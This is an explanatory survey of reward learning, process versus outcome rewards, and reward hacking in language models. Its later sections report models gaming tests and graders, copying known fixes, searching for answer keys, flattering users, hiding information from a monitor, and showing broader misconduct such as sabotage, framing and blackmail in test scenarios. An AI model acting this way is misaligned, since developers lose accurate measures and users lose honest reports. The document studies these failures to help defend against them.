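
In a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards, robots learned more from instructive demonstrations than from efficient ones. A program generated both kinds, so the experiment shows what a good teacher could achieve, not how people actually teach.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds a strategy that a robot can calculate while it works, and that is exactly optimal when a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies related ideas to coaching people. It draws on work that includes AssistanceZero, a method for solving larger assistance games.

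### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor describe in a formula. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on such judgements. As in the experiment with the simulated hand, a person watches two short clips and says which is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each step in a clip a number, and the numbers add up to totals R₁ and R₂. The method assumes that

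P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the totals are 3 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the person's actual answers more probable, so it changes little if the person chooses clip 1, but lowers R₁ and raises R₂ considerably if they choose clip 2. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and people compare clips of its new behaviour, which they can do without understanding the algorithm.

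Totals of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, because only the difference matters. So a comparison can show which of two clips is better, but not whether either is acceptable.

People's time is limited, so the choice of clips matters. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, explains that Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. For a language model, people compare two answers to the same request instead of clips, and the reward model scores each answer.

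This method learns the objective but doesn't give the agent the kind of uncertainty that Russell recommends. Disagreement between the reward models helps to choose questions, but the agent then maximises the predicted reward much as it would maximise a hand-written formula.

### Behaviour does not determine preferences

All these methods infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

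For example, someone who mops the floor every morning might want a clean floor and act sensibly to get it, want a dirty floor and always do the opposite of what would achieve it, or want nothing and mop anyway. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't tell them apart. More generally, any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how the person turns goals into actions.

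Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual scientific response to this kind of problem, does not help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, and this takes very little code. The explanation in which the person wants nothing may be shorter than the sensible one, because it needs to describe only the person's behaviour, not their goals and biases. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, but nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely, and they call their central results semi-formal.

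Everitt and colleagues' theorem on corrupt rewards applies here too, so a machine that learns only from the person's behavior isn't guaranteed to avoid a very bad result.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, because observation alone cannot supply them. They are somewhat encouraged that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. They also accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on many well-specified problems.

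The methods above already contain assumptions of this kind. Inverse reward design assumes that designers write rewards that work in the training world, and the comparison formula assumes that people usually choose the better clip and otherwise err at random. The practical dispute is therefore whether designers can describe human error accurately enough. Russell agrees in *If We Succeed* that this is difficult. A machine that assumes people are perfectly rational may conclude that a chess player who makes a losing move wanted to lose.

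Assuming random errors is safer than assuming none, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose someone would be 1 point better off refusing a biscuit but always takes it. Under an exponential rule like the one for comparing clips, each biscuit taken multiplies by e (about 2.7) the odds that the person is 1 point better off with it rather than 1 point worse off. After ten biscuits, a machine that began with equal odds would put them at about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind would raise them further.

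### Goals that the machine never considers

A machine using Bayes' rule can't discover a goal to which it initially gave zero probability, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero. If Alice's robot had considered only two values for a lava square, 0 and +100, the worst case for the direct route would be −2, and the cautious robot would drive into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count it as a key limitation that their method considers only weighted sums of features. If the robot described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would match what Alice wanted. Russell's claim that a robot in an assistance game can't leave people worse off also depends on assumptions about which rewards the robot considers possible.

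A designer can respond by having the robot consider more possible rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards can be much richer than the set of rewards a designer could write. But the more rewards the robot considers, the more likely every route is to look terrible under at least one of them. A robot that planned for the worst case might then do nothing useful.

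### Several people and changing preferences

Most machines affect more than one person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches several people and then maximises the sum of their rewards. Anyone who knows this has a reason to exaggerate their preferences. If one flatmate slightly prefers a warm room and another strongly prefers a cool one, the first might act as though the cold were unbearable. Results from voting theory suggest that no method will remove the problem entirely. Fickinger and colleagues find that it is somewhat reduced when people have to act out a false preference, because they lose reward by doing so.

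Preferences also change, and a machine could change them deliberately. Russell's main example in *Human Compatible* is software that chooses what people see on social media. If it earns reward for clicks, it can earn more by making users more predictable, for instance by making their political views more extreme. The book blames this for a resurgence of fascism, while *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that it "may be contributing" to polarisation. Neither work offers measurements. A machine that tries to satisfy people's preferences could have a similar incentive to change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and Russell lists this among the unsolved problems.

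### A learned reward is also a proxy

A reward model is an estimate of what people want, so it can differ from the designers' goal just as a written formula can. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the two alike. It assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly and that the agent optimises an approximation, which the designers may have inferred from people's choices. The earlier results on proxies therefore still apply to learned rewards, including the fall in true quality when an agent optimises a reward model too hard.

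Russell would keep the agent uncertain about the objective instead of letting it trust a single estimate. This could work when people have given no guidance. If several reward models were trained on data without lava, they will probably assign it different rewards, and a cautious agent can stay away or ask.

Leaving the objective uncertain works less well when people have given the wrong guidance. People mistakenly thought the simulated hand was holding the object, so any number of reward models trained on their ratings would have agreed with each other, and the agent would have had no reason to be cautious. The same applies to chatbots whose raters prefer flattering answers. To correct such errors, designers need either evidence unaffected by the raters' mistake, such as a view from another camera, or a model of human error that accounts for that mistake.

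## Should an agent be rewarded for its results or for its steps?

Russell and Norvig's advice favours an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. A process reward scores each step that leads to it. Some researchers prefer process rewards because an agent rewarded only for results may achieve them in ways people would not accept. Early experiments on mathematics problems gave some support to process rewards, but models have since learned to game them too.

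### Early comparisons on mathematics problems

A language model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. An outcome reward would give this solution full marks.

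*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first detailed comparison of the two approaches on a language task. The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. In the outcome version, a model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that ended in the right answer, and repeated the procedure. In the process version, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

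Each trained model then generated 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model learns from people's labels for each step. People also checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems per model.

| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
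|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's full solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's full solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's full solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on full solutions, and it needed much less text, since a final answer takes one to four tokens (words or parts of words) to write down and a full solution takes hundreds. But models trained on final answers made more mistakes in their reasoning. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters who checked the steps often disagreed. The 19.8% in the table would be 7.9% if it counted only mistakes that both raters marked, and 31.7% if it counted mistakes that either rater marked.

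The outcome reward model judged steps fairly well. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues used its scores to train the model that had never seen people's full solutions, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. Wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, but manipulating a user may be a good way to get a high satisfaction rating.

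*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer advantage for process rewards on harder problems. An OpenAI team paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

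The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. Process labels still did better, although they came from the large process reward model rather than from people. The team also found that labelling was about 2.6 times as efficient when they concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing.

However, Lightman and colleagues used the process reward only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Choosing among solutions this way gives a model far less opportunity to exploit the grader's mistakes than training does.

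Both studies used models much weaker than today's. Later work has made the two approaches harder to separate, because rewards for steps can be calculated entirely from results. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how developers now avoid paying people to label steps. They have a model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 14 of 16 continuations succeed, the step scores 0.875.

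Models can also learn to judge steps from outcome rewards alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models were rewarded only for correctly judging whether a whole attempt had succeeded, but they also got better at finding the first wrong step. The gains were smaller for agents that use tools than for mathematics, because these agents often fail by leaving something out. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) got its best results by training a reward model on both outcome and step labels.

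### The case against process rewards

A process reward model is another proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this as one reason for not using one to train its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how R1-Zero, the first version of the model, learned from simple rules instead. A program compared the model's answer with the known one or ran its code against tests, and other rules checked the format. R1-Zero's success rate on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

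DeepSeek had tried process reward models and also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct. Models may label steps unreliably, and people can't label enough of them. The company suspected that making a model reason as people do would stop it from finding better methods.

These objections do not all favour results over steps. DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, because the model being trained could game those as well. For general requests, where no rule could check the answer, it used reward models trained on preferences, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, since longer training risked reward hacking. Its main choice was therefore between a rule and a learned grader.

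DeepSeek ended up rewarding one feature of the reasoning steps as well as the results. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so when the company trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly lowered performance, but people preferred the result.

Later experiments show how models game process rewards. The method depends largely on how the designer combines the step scores. If the reward is the sum of the scores, ten steps that score 0.9 each add up to 9 points and five add up to only 4.5, so a model can raise its reward by adding needless steps. If the reward is the lowest score of any step, padding doesn't help, but a model can do well by writing very little.

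In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on AIME problems using only the scores of process reward models. Its rewards rose above 0.9 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. Under one reward model, it learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Under another, which judged a solution by its worst step, it wrote short texts with too little substance to contain mistakes. The high rewards for failed solutions are more worrying than the low accuracy itself, because a model this small would probably have solved few AIME problems under any reward.

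*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a model that put its whole solution into a single step, which defeated the purpose of checking each step. Adding a reward for verified final answers helped, but when the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward, training still collapsed after 365 training steps. Process rewards can also be nearly uninformative. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), coding agents earned an average process reward of 0.4894 on tasks they solved and 0.4818 on tasks they didn't.

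### The return of step and rubric grading

Rules like DeepSeek's work only if a program can check the answer. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare, and a correct final number doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek therefore returned to grading the reasoning. It trained one model to look for mistakes in proofs, added a check on whether the reported mistakes were real, and used that model's judgements to train another model to write proofs.

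For other open-ended tasks, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular request. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and these checks determine the reward. The criteria for a medical answer might include naming the likely causes and telling the patient when to seek help. Rubrics can cover the result, the steps or both. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), they have become a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers.

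*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the error in the grader's score into random noise and bias, such as higher scores for long answers, flattery and answers that include claims about their own quality. Training can raise the score by exploiting the bias instead of improving the answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early case in which models added long evaluations of their own work to fool the grader.

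*Rubric Dropout* found that models trained on medical and scientific rubrics learned to score higher with the training grader without writing answers that a stronger grader judged better. It leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on any fixed set. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for weaknesses before training by simulating a model that games the rubric, then repairs the rubric. Both methods make gaming harder, but leaving out some criteria wouldn't remove a bias that affects all of them.

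### Four rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares several kinds of reward. The team wants a reward to be practical for large-scale training, faithful to what the user wants and hard to game, but finds that most rewards meet only two of these conditions. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Language-model graders are also practical and cover more, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful to what users want and hard to game, but they can't review enough work.

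When the team trained a model to fix software bugs, tests checked the finished code but not how the agent had produced it. Some agents found the published fix instead of working one out. The team added a monitor that checked each agent's commands, network access and file changes, and reduced the reward for suspicious behavior. The table gives averages over three sets of bugs.

| Result | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
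|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. But the team used the same type of monitor to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so the 0.6% excludes any shortcut it failed to recognise. The team tried to reduce this problem by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding the shortcuts they found to the monitor's list.

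For web pages, the team used a grader with a checklist of about 26 items per task. When the grader saw only the code and screenshots, models learned to write ever longer code to raise their scores. The team then had a program click, scroll and fill in forms, and graded what happened. Code length stayed stable and the pages improved. This agrees with Russell and Norvig's advice, since the better grader measured what the page did.

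Users know best what they want, but they rarely say clearly whether they got it. In conversations between Alibaba's engineers and a coding assistant, 76.6% of the engineers' replies after the opening request were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on these reactions still raised the share of bugs fixed on one test from 54.2% to 59.8%.

The team used another agent to grade whole programs written from a description. The grader sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failures. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best of several programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but still more detailed instructions lowered the share to 59.6%.

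The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, so developers must keep improving their graders. The team's experiments support this for the rewards it tried but don't show that every fixed reward must fail.

### Approving steps in advance

Process rewards may also weaken an agent's incentive to change people's preferences. Uesato and colleagues point out that if people judge each action separately, a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

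Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts expected later rewards as well as the immediate one. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, so training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

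The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. The agent gains nothing from setting up a trick that will succeed later.

In one experiment, a language model from Google's Gemini family first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. The code was rewarded for the share of the tests it passed. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set each earn 1 point, and the model's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total reward, which is 1.6 for the thorough tests and 2 for the trivial ones, so it favours trivial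 tests. MONA trains that step only on the reward for the tests themselves, which is 1 for either set, so it doesn't encourage the model to make the tests easy.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code, although both versions used the same graders. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the experiment less like normal training.

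MONA can also reduce performance that people want. If AlphaGo had been trained with MONA, it would probably not have learned Move 37 from an overseer who would have rejected the move. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

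The approval must not depend on results. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the wording of the summary, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, the model did not hide it, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information. But when the researchers based the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the model hid nationality in its summaries again.

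MONA rules out the easy method of scoring a step by how often its continuations succeed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up study, still lists how best to construct the approval as an open problem.

### What remains of the advice

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome rewards when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process rewards otherwise. The later evidence mostly supports this. When a program can check the result, such as a whole-number answer or the winner of a game, rewarding steps adds work and new loopholes. For software, designers can often measure more of the result before they grade the agent's conduct. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test for agents that build on their own code over many stages, checks the program after each stage and usually retests what worked before, which gives the agent frequent feedback on its code. In a proof, the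 steps are part of the result, so grading them is consistent with Russell and Norvig's advice.

An objective should limit the methods an agent can use when people object to the methods themselves. A bank, for example, must not consider nationality even if doing so would make its decisions more accurate. Limits are also needed when the measured result is only evidence of what the designer wants. A programmer at work who finds a published fix for a bug may have done a good job. But a developer training a model already has the fix and wants a model that can repair new bugs, so copying the fix defeats the purpose even though the code ends up correct.

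Designers must also be able to enforce the limit. The Qwen team's monitor checked a record of commands and network access, while the loan monitor read text that the model had written and could learn to disguise. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) warns that models' written reasoning has the same problem, because penalising suspicious thoughts in training can teach a model to hide them and keep cheating. A penalty based on what the agent did is therefore more dependable than one based on the agent's own account of it.

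## How do language models game their tests, graders and ratings?

Developers train language models using tests, answer keys and people's ratings, and models have found ways to do well on all of these without doing what the developers wanted. Some results are trivial, such as a habit of mentioning goblins, but others matter more. In some experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tests also behaved worse in tasks unrelated to programming.

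### What stands in for the goal

Developers usually measure programming with unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. For mathematics and other reasoning, they often use an answer key. A conversation has no right answer to check, so they use a reward model trained on people's comparisons, or count how often users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Rogero points out that these measures are proxies for what developers want, which is working code, competent work and helpful conversation, and that none captures it completely.

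A model that games a measure during training earns reward for the trick and becomes more likely to repeat it. If a finished model games a test, its score is misleading. NIST, the US government's standards agency, discusses both problems and advises developers to design training tasks so that models don't settle on unintended solutions.

A small example shows how code can pass its tests without solving the problem. Suppose a developer wants a function that says whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The developer tests the function on 2000, 2023 and 2024. One model writes the full rule. Another forgets the exception and checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. A third writes

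return year in (2000, 2024)

which answers yes for those two years and no for every other year. All three programs pass.

| Year | Right answer | Full rule | Divisible by 4 | List of two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the developer now added 1900 to the tests, the honest attempt would fail and the list would still pass, so the cheat would earn more reward. Testing 2028 would catch the list, as long as the model can't see the test. If it can, it may add 2028 to the list.

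An agent that can edit files can also cheat by changing the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming tasks in which agents could easily do this or write code for specific test cases. It compares three ways to detect the cheating: extra tests that the agent never saw, a language model that judged the agent's work, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases. Hidden tests are a flawed detector because code with honest mistakes fails them too. For example, a leap-year program that checks only for divisibility by 4 would fail a hidden test on 1900, even if its author did not try to cheat.

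### Cheating despite instructions

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were exploiting the code that scored their work. It also tested whether extra instructions would stop them. Rogero reproduces the results for one task, which involved speeding up a model's training.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
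| Use only approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| Do not "reward hack" | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of 5, so METR may have run each version only 20 times. In that case, 70% and 80% differ by two runs, and the table is weak evidence that any wording raised or lowered the rate. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

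According to Rogero, agents sometimes mention an instruction in their written reasoning and then ignore it. In an excerpt from the training of an OpenAI model, the model describes how to fake a result for one of the tests and ends with "Let's hack." Kunvar Thaman, who built another test for reward hacking, found that models explained the exploit in their written reasoning in 72% of cases, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

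Blocking one route may lead an agent to look for another. According to Rogero, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands its coding agents had used to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried others. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched the internet for the answer key. The model succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

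Similar behaviour occurs when people use coding agents for ordinary work. Rogero cites the research organisation Transluce's analysis of transcripts from real coding sessions. Some agents falsely claimed to have finished a task, and others weakened the checks on their own work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

### Looking up the answer

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that people have already fixed in public software projects, so an agent with internet access can look for the fix. In June 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reported an audit of this behaviour conducted by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool.

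Cursor had an AI agent review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to solve problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. The reviewer saw each problem and everything the model did, but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions. In 57% of all attempts, the model found the corrected code on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which came with the task files and included changes made after the bug was reported.

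In one case from a related benchmark, the model first tried to reproduce a bug from 2019. The installed copy of the program was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The model inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

Cursor then removed the version history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

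These results suggest that Opus could have fixed most of the bugs it looked up. If it could have fixed none of them itself, its score would have fallen by 63%, from 87.1% to about 32%, but it fell by only 14 points. The model apparently copied many fixes because copying was easier. Even the 14-point fall may overstate how much it depended on copying, because the restrictions also stopped it from using the web for ordinary purposes such as reading documentation.

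The audit's 63% figure also depends on an AI reviewer's judgement. Jain notes that the amount of cheating varied with the instructions, and that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed the later changes from the version history. Cursor has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own benchmark as an alternative, but it reported that its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro.

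### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery.

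A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback counts for a fifth as much as the main reward, the honest answer earns

0.8 + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.88

and the flattering one earns 0.68. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer earns 1.2 and the flattering one earns 1.4. The scores for each answer are the same in both cases, but the change in weights makes flattery the better choice. The published collections record few such errors of weighting.

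OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. The model generally did well on automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations used in launch decisions measured flattery. In a trial with a few users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update. The trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that flatters them will also do well in a trial that counts thumbs-up clicks.

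OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. It promised to test future models for flattery and to block launches over concerns about behaviour, even when the measurements look good. The company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so it is unclear how much the feedback signal contributed.

### A reward that favoured goblins

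OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of words like "goblin" and "gremlin" to a single reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Later models used such words even more.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. The instructions for the personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference. But OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy. Among answers to the same problem, this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

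The designers meant to reward a playful style, but the reward also favoured a few words that often went with that style, including "goblin". The model could then get a higher reward by using those words, whether or not they made an answer more playful.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The company thinks a feedback loop made the habit worse. It used some of the model's answers as examples in later training, and those examples mentioned goblins. The training data for GPT-5.5 also contained a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

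In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than the previous model, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Removing the reward did not by itself remove what models had learned from it, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins.

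### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a more serious case, in which cheating spread to other kinds of misconduct. They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also behaved badly in tests unrelated to the training. The researchers' list of results, quoted by the news site CyberScoop, includes sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

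Anthropic's most reliable remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated, but the misconduct did not spread to other behavior. This may be because a model with permission to cheat is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to disregard its developers' wishes. But Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works, and that it has known gaps.

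In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to expect wrong answers, so a model could pass only by cheating. They described the available cheats in the model's instructions. By the end of training, every model they counted as having learned to cheat was cheating almost all the time.

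They then tested the models for other misconduct. In one scenario, the model is a trading assistant at a financial firm. It learns from emails that the firm will give it a larger role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it could invent a violation. In another, the firm is about to install a system that could detect the model's misbehaviour, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. Models that had learned to cheat did worse on the tests overall than models that had not. Models told in training that cheating was acceptable did cheat, but they scored about as well as those that had never learned to.

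Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to cheat in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke favourably of cheating, defended it in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor guide to what it would learn from further training. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

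Learning to cheat does not always lead to wider misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models. The models often learned to cheat, but their wider misconduct varied greatly. Two training runs of the same small model, differing only in their random starting conditions, produced models that framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. With a larger model from the same family, the figures were 25% and 15%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat when its instructions described the cheats, but its other behaviour hardly changed.

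Some of the misconduct may come from how researchers teach models to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found that training on documents about cheating made two of their four models behave worse before any reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny note that the same study found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Developers who train a model on tasks with loopholes therefore can't assume that the misconduct will stay within those tasks, or that giving the model permission to cheat will contain it.

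### Siding with the grader

A model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without learning anything about graders in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a broader habit they call reward-seeking, in which a model changes its behaviour to suit whatever it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

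The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

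Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool on a programming task, though using the tool was the way to succeed. A late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The model went along with the grader both times, even though the documents in the second case described a leadership that wanted the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader made much less difference.

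The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences. In earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that others wanted the same thing, so a model that used a certain coding style might have been trying to please its users.

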